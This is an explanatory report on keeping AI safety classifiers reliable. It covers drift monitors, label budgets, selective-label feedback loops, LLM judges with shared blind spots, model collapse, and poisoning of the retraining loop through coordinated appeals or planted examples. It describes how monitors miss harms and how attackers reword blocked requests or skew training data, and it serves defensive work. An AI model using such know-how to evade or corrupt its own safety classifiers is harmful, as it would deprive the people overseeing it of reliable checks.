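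1. Label 300 exchanges from current traffic and retrain the probes on them.
2. Test the new probes on another 300 labelled exchanges.
3. Accept them if recall is at most five percentage points below its level before the drift, and wrong blocks are at most five points above theirs.
4. Otherwise, add 300 more training labels and try again, up to four attempts in total.
5. If all four fail, fine-tune the classifier itself.

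To test this, Sandoval and Topcu used Llama Guard 3 and ten categories of harm that they had left out of the probes' training. They introduced each category gradually ten times, making 100 episodes. The procedure repaired 79 of them without fine-tuning, including 64 on the first attempt. The median number of labels used was 600, including the 300 for testing. When they removed the limit and used all the data they had, the procedure repaired 87.

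The word "repaired" overstates the result. In the 79 successful episodes, the new probes had higher recall than the old ones 44 times, the same recall 27 times and lower recall 8 times, with a median gain of 1.4 percentage points. The old probes may already have been good enough in many episodes. The test was also imprecise, because recall measured on 300 exchanges had a standard error of three to seven points, about as large as the five-point tolerance.

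Sandoval and Topcu fine-tuned the classifier only once. This raised its recall by about 6 points but usually caused too many wrong blocks until they also retrained the probes. On a larger test set, the original classifier with updated probes also passed. The failure that prompted the fine-tuning therefore came from the small size of the first test set, and the experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning was necessary.

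The monitor detected all 100 episodes, but at the median alarm, the new category already made up 11.5% of traffic. By then, about 7,300 exchanges had passed since the category first appeared, roughly 420 of them belonging to it. The monitor also raised false alarms on 14 of 90 streams without drift. An ordinary KS monitor also detected all 100 episodes, slightly later (at 13.4% of traffic) but with no false alarms. The simpler monitor may be the better choice for detection alone, but the probes can also correct decisions.

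In longer runs, the repairs caused a more serious problem. After each one, the system added the new category to its baseline for normal traffic, and in two of five runs this eventually stopped the monitor from detecting another category. The system requests labels only after an alarm, so the developer would have no way to tell whether the classifier was missing the new harm.

All of this drift was artificial, and the repair procedure ran on one classifier with one set of English prompts and single answers. The method also requires access to the classifier's activations. A policy change alone would not trigger the monitor, because the same traffic would produce the same estimates. The developer would have to relabel examples under the new policy and retrain the probes.

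### How often to collect fresh labels

Waiting for an alarm is not enough, because correct labels can change while the traffic stays the same. Even a monitor that collects labels can be slow to detect the change. Priye and colleagues' monitor labelled 5% of traffic, and within 2,000 probes (checks on traffic) it caught a 2.5% change in correct outcomes only 11.3% of the time. If the 2,000 probes were all the traffic it watched, it had only about 100 labels, of which two or three would have reflected the change. The test used the request-sorting program, so the exact figure may not apply to a safety classifier, but any monitor with so few labels would struggle to detect such a small change.

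The number of labels collected each day determines how long a change goes unnoticed. Suppose a classifier normally misclassifies 5% of exchanges, and a change raises this to 7.5%. The developer needs to label about 540 randomly chosen exchanges to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. This takes between five and six days at 100 labels a day, and almost four weeks at 20 a day. On a service with a million exchanges a day, the classifier would make about 25,000 extra mistakes each day during that time.

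Checking precision separately for each kind of harm takes many more labels. Priye and colleagues calculated how many are needed to show, with 95% confidence, that precision is at least 90%. If the true precision is 95%, 179 labelled flags give an 80% chance of showing this. Checking 50 categories at once takes 450 flags for each. If the true precision is only 91%, each category needs 13,407. A developer with a small review team should therefore check a few broad groups often and reserve detailed checks for the most dangerous kinds of harm.

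Some events require new work regardless of the schedule. A policy change needs new labels before the revised classifier goes live. A model update requires rescoring stored examples, but usually not relabelling them. After an alarm, a few hundred labels may be enough to choose a remedy, judging by Sandoval and Topcu's median of 600.

Between these events, reviewers still need a steady supply of exchanges that weren't chosen because of an alarm, which they can get from weighted audits of unflagged traffic. Rare misses take a long time to find this way, so a developer who can't tolerate weeks of undetected failures has to pay for more labels or keep testing the classifier with new attacks.

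## How a classifier shapes its own future training data

The deployed classifier determines much of its successor's training data. Reviewers label the content it flags, and those labels help train the next version, which then flags content for reviewers in turn. If the first version misses most cases of some harm, reviewers see few of them and the second version has few examples to learn from.

### Two types of harm

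Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million exchanges in a month. Of these, 1,000 contain one type of harm, A, and 1,000 contain another, B. Version 0 of the classifier flags 10,000 exchanges, including 90% of A and 20% of B.

| Harmful exchanges | Type A | Type B | Share that is B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Flagged | 900 | 200 | 18% |
| Missed | 100 | 800 | 89% |
| Flagged, plus misses found by a 1% audit | 901 | 208 | 19% |
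| The same, counting each audited miss 100 times | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |

If the developer adds only the confirmed flags to the training set, B supplies 18% of the new harmful examples. Those 200 examples may still improve detection of B, but version 0 could already detect them, so they probably contain little information about the other 800.

The damage is much worse if the developer also assumes that every unflagged exchange is benign. Type B then enters the training set with 200 harmful labels and 800 benign ones. If nothing in the text separates the 200 from the 800, a classifier that learns these labels perfectly will give every B exchange a score of 0.2. At a threshold of 0.5, it would stop catching B altogether, while its recall on A would rise to 100%.

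A random audit of 1% of the unflagged traffic would cover about 100,000 exchanges and find about one missed example of A and eight of B. Adding those nine to the training set hardly changes B's share. But each had a 1 in 100 chance of selection, so counting each one 100 times, as in the weighted estimates from production logs, restores the true balance on average. With so much weight on only eight examples of B, the classifier could memorise them in training, so they are more useful as a basis for synthetic examples of B.

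### Labels that exist only for some cases

This is a version of the selective labels problem, a term that Lakkaraju and colleagues coined in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). In their bail example, a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists social media moderation among the other areas where the problem occurs.

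D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering this problem at a company that made very small loans. When an AI system would have refused a loan that an officer had approved, the repayment record showed which of them was right, but there was no record to check when the system would have approved a loan that the officer had refused.

The same thing happens when a developer compares two classifiers using old labels. Suppose the new version flags 900 exchanges that reviewers have already read, 120 of them harmful, and 300 unread ones that the old version let through. The new version's precision is 10% if none of the 300 is harmful and 35% if all of them are. The existing labels can't narrow that range, but reviewers can find the actual figure by reading the 300. A lender can't do the same, because a refused loan never produces a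 repayment record. An unflagged exchange stays in the log until the developer deletes it.

Training on flagged cases also changes what the classifier estimates. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) expresses this as a difference between two probabilities. The developer wants P(Y = 1 | X), the chance that an exchange with features X is harmful, but labels from flagged exchanges give P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance that such an exchange is harmful if the old version flagged it. If 1% of all chemistry questions are harmful but 30% of flagged ones are, a classifier trained only on flagged questions may score ordinary chemistry questions far too high.

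The 2018 paper suggests, as a partial remedy, treating human experts' decisions as labels where the experts are consistent and confident. That may be reasonable for experienced professionals, but it would be dangerous with a classifier, since version 0 could consistently pass a kind of B that it doesn't recognise.

The choice of test cases can greatly affect a classifier's test results. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) tested the social network's automated moderation on 336 posts that Bluesky had labelled and on the 336 unlabelled posts most similar to known harmful content. The system flagged 92.6% of the labelled posts and 14.0% of the unlabelled ones. Neither figure measures its recall, because some of the unlabelled posts were probably harmless, and the labelled posts may have been labelled partly because the same system had flagged them. Of 36 missed posts examined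 in the study, 22 had scored just below the threshold for flagging, so sampling posts with scores near the threshold would have found them.

### When the loop runs away

Selective labels can keep a developer from learning about some cases without making the problem worse each round. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) worked out when a feedback loop does get worse by studying software that decides where to send police.

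In a simple model of predictive policing, an urn holds red balls for one area and black balls for another. Each day the police draw a ball, visit the matching area and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of that colour. The share of red balls is the system's estimate of the share of crime that happens in the red area, and it is also the probability that the police go there next.

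If the two areas have the same crime rate and the process starts with one ball of each colour, the long-run share of red balls is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the process eventually sends the police to the area with the 11% rate every time.

In predictive policing, residents' reports weaken the feedback loop because they arrive whether or not the police visit. Ensign and colleagues simulated police visits to the two areas of Oakland with the most recorded incidents, where the busier area should have received 56.7% of visits. When the simulation used only crimes that the police discovered, that area ended up with every visit. Under the paper's formula, giving accurate residents' reports the same weight as discoveries lowers its share to about 60%. If reports have only a tenth of the total weight, its share is about 78%. A chatbot is probably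 closer to the case where reports have little weight, since users rarely report missed harm.

The urn model fits a review team that divides its time between kinds of traffic according to how much harm it has already found in each. It fits classifier training less well, because a classifier can learn about type A without forgetting type B, so type B's 18% share need not shrink to zero. The danger is greatest when labels come only from traffic selected for review, past findings determine what is selected next, and reviewers' time is limited.

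The researchers propose discarding discovered crimes in proportion to how often the police visit each area. If the police spend 90% of their time in one area and 10% in another, the system ignores 90% of the crimes they find in the first and 10% of those they find in the second. In simulations, this brought the split between areas close to the true crime rates, though the results remained noisy for PredPol, a commercial policing program. The method can't help with an area that the police never visit, so for a classifier, every unflagged exchange needs some chance of review.

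### Missing answers and changed behaviour

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* notes that many chatbots answer a blocked request with a standard refusal. The log may therefore contain that refusal instead of the main model's answer. A reviewer then can't tell whether the main model would have refused anyway. Labelling the whole exchange harmful would cause the same problem as mislabelled refusals in synthetic data.

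The developer can run blocked prompts through the main model offline and have reviewers label the answers. This recovers the missing answers but doesn't show what the user would have asked next. For mild harms, the developer could instead let through a small random share of flagged exchanges to see what actually happens. The developer should not do this with questions about biological weapons.

Blocks also change what people send. Suppose 1,000 nurses each ask a question about drug doses every day, each repeating their own question word for word, and the classifier wrongly blocks 100 of them. If 60 of those nurses stop asking, the next day brings 940 questions and 40 wrong blocks. The false-positive rate has fallen from 10% to 4.3%, although the classifier hasn't changed. Rescoring the first day's questions would show that the rate on them is still 10%.

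Attackers are more likely to reword the request, as they did when Anthropic tested blocking based on self-assessment. An unflagged exchange that follows several flags in the same session is therefore worth reviewing, although this review will miss attackers who never trigger a flag.

### Blind spots that models share

Many developers now use language models to write the training examples, label them and judge the finished classifier. Suppose the same model labels the examples and judges the classifier, and it detects 90% of one type of harmful content, A, but only 20% of another, B. A classifier that reproduces the model's labels perfectly will score 100% recall when that model also labels the test set. If the test set contains equal numbers of A and B, the classifier's real recall is 55%.

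*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measured this kind of error with maths problems, whose answers a program can check. A small Qwen model answered each problem, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answer without seeing the correct one. A stronger model replaced the rejected answers, and the small model trained on the replacements. Over several rounds, GPT-4o-mini's judgments implied an error rate of about 3%, but the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%.

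An untrained copy of the small model stayed near 13%, so the training itself made the model worse. The experiment used a single training run, and repeated training on rejected cases eventually broke the model's output format. It is therefore weak evidence about whether such loops usually do harm, but much better evidence that a developer who measured errors only through GPT-4o-mini would not have noticed the decline.

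Choosing models from different companies didn't prevent the problem. GPT-4o-mini accepted 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest Qwen model and 55% of those from one with 14 billion parameters, probably because better models make subtler mistakes. On harder problems, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1 cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 42% to about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so it must have rejected roughly 15% of the correct ones. If a labeller that strict were used for a rare harm, most of its "harmful" labels would be wrong.

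Rajput and colleagues also predict that when training does work, the errors the judge detects disappear and the ones it accepts remain. If a model is wrong 39% of the time and the judge accepts 42% of those errors, about 16% of answers could stay wrong however many rounds follow. Their own training never improved a model, so only a simulation supports this theoretical prediction.

A classifier may score well on machine-written tests because they are easier than real cases, rather than because of a shared blind spot. Mazza and Levi's trained GPT-4.1-nano did better on synthetic health advice than on real cases, but the gap was similar before training, when the model scored 0.91 on the synthetic cases and 0.80 on the real ones.

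### Does model collapse apply to classifiers?

Model collapse is the decline of generative models that train on earlier models' output. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text and had it write a new dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process. Performance fell, and later models wrote text that the original model would never have produced. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance degraded only slightly.

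Rare cases disappear from the training data first. If a harm appears once in 10,000 exchanges and each generation of a model trains on 10,000 exchanges sampled from the previous one, there is a 37% chance that the first training set contains no example of it. A model trained only on that set would be unlikely to produce the harm again.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't usually throw away their old data. They trained successive generations of language models on short stories. When each generation's output replaced the previous dataset, the error on test stories rose. When they added the output to the existing data, the error stayed level or fell. The amount of data alone didn't explain the difference, because performance still declined when they replaced the old data with a larger synthetic set. With models that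 generate faces, keeping the old data only slowed the decline, and details such as glasses disappeared.

Later work mostly supports keeping the original data. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that well-behaved models avoid collapse if data accumulate, but that others can still collapse badly. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) finds that collapse doesn't occur if newly collected real data are weighted above a certain minimum. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) finds that the error at most doubles in a simple statistical model. It rises to 1.74 times its initial value with 20 real samples at the start, followed by batches of 10 generated ones.

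Other results sound more alarming. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) states that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, and *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% can halt progress. The results conflict partly because papers define collapse differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. A model that stops improving as its dataset grows has collapsed under one definition but is stable under another. Schaeffer and colleagues consider most of the catastrophic predictions unrealistic, but they take seriously the loss of rare cases, which for a safety classifier are usually the harmful ones.

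These results apply only partly to classifiers. A language model, not the classifier, writes the synthetic training text, and that model usually isn't retrained on it. The text could still become less varied if the developer generated each round's examples from the previous round's and discarded the real ones. Labels are the greater concern because the old classifier can supply them directly.

Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, studied classifiers in exactly this position. In their example, a rare kind of input is missing from the first training set, so the classifier has to guess its label and may guess wrong. In every later round, a share α of new labels comes from the previous version and the rest are correct. The classifier keeps all its data and follows the majority. If α is at most one half, the correct labels eventually catch up. Above one half, they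 may never do so. Working through their argument, the chance that a wrong guess lasts forever is at least

2α − 1,

which is 20% when α is 0.6 and 80% when it is 0.9.

In the two-type example, a developer who labeled all 9,990,000 unflagged exchanges as benign would be taking 99.9% of the labels from version 0. Errors on the rare input would hardly affect overall accuracy, so a developer who checked only that figure could easily miss them.

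The stall isn't inevitable. Amin and colleagues describe two training methods that recover for any α below 1. One occasionally releases a classifier that answers at random, which no company could do with a safety system. The other assumes that any label contradicting the previous version is correct, but in a real log such a label might be a reviewer's mistake. A developer who records where each label came from can give human labels more weight instead of using either method.

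*Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (2024) shows that retraining a classifier on its own predictions instead of the original noisy labels can raise accuracy, because the first round of training averages out random mistakes in those labels. Retraining this way would not correct version 0's failure to recognise B, because that mistake is systematic.

### Poisoning the data

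Someone can also corrupt the loop on purpose. They might try to get harmful content labelled benign, perhaps by appealing against many correct flags, or to get benign content labelled harmful so that the next version blocks a competitor's customers or a political group.

The number of bad examples matters less than what they are about and whether the pipeline multiplies them. Sangfor's system expands each confirmed group of examples into about 4,000, so without the staff's check, 30 planted exchanges could grow more than 130-fold. The resulting batch would equal only about 2% of Sangfor's original 200,000 records, but it could be nearly all of the classifier's training data on one topic. Ming and colleagues report no attempt to poison the loop, so it is unknown how well the check works against a deliberate attack.

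Limiting how many appeals each account can add to the training data makes it harder for an attacker to skew that data. If 1,000 ordinary accounts file one appeal each and five coordinated accounts file 2,000 between them, the five supply two thirds of the appeals. With a limit of three per account, they supply 15 out of 1,015, or 1.5%. The attacker can respond by opening more accounts, so the limit works best where accounts are hard to create or where appeals from new accounts get less weight.

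If bad examples get into the training data, the developer needs to be able to undo their effects. Retraining from the base model, as Sangfor does, makes this easier but doesn't clean the production log. While the classifier trained on the bad examples was running, it determined which exchanges people reviewed and may have suggested labels for them. The developer also has to find those exchanges before the next round of training.

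### What the safeguards cost

The costs below use the two-type example and assume that one reviewer makes 400 decisions a week.

| Safeguard | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Record of each example's origin | Some engineering and a little storage | Finds no errors by itself |
| Fixed test set of 2,000 exchanges, with two human labels each | 10 weeks of one reviewer's time, then relabelling when the policy changes | Covers only harms that someone included |
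| Independent human label on 5% of model-labelled examples | 200 decisions for a batch of 4,000 | Catches repeated mistakes more easily than rare ones |
| Permanent random audit of 100 unflagged exchanges a day | Almost two full-time reviewers | Finds about one missed harm every four months |

A developer should start by recording where each example came from, because these records take little effort to keep and often can't be reconstructed later. Each record should include the example's source, the classifier version that selected it, its chance of selection, and the person or model that labelled it. A synthetic example also needs a link to the case it came from, so that if that case turns out to be planted or mislabelled, the developer can remove all its variants together.

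The fixed test set is the most efficient way to check for known harms. With 100 examples of B, a measured recall of 20% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, which is precise enough to show that version 0 misses most of B. The developer must draw these examples from red-team work and audits as well as from flags, because version 0 would get a perfect score on a set built only from its own flags. The developer must also keep the examples out of training.

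Independent labels are most useful on examples where the first model had high confidence, because models with the same blind spot can confidently agree on a wrong label. A second model is cheaper than a person and can label far more examples. The results with GPT-4o-mini are a reason to test any second model against human labels before relying on it, even if it comes from another company.

The random audit seems inefficient because it makes only one discovery every four months. Most of its budget should go to exchanges that score high or follow a flag, and the rest to a smaller sample of everything else. That sample will rarely include a harm as uncommon as B, but it can reveal a harm that has become common without raising any scores, which the other three safeguards could miss entirely.
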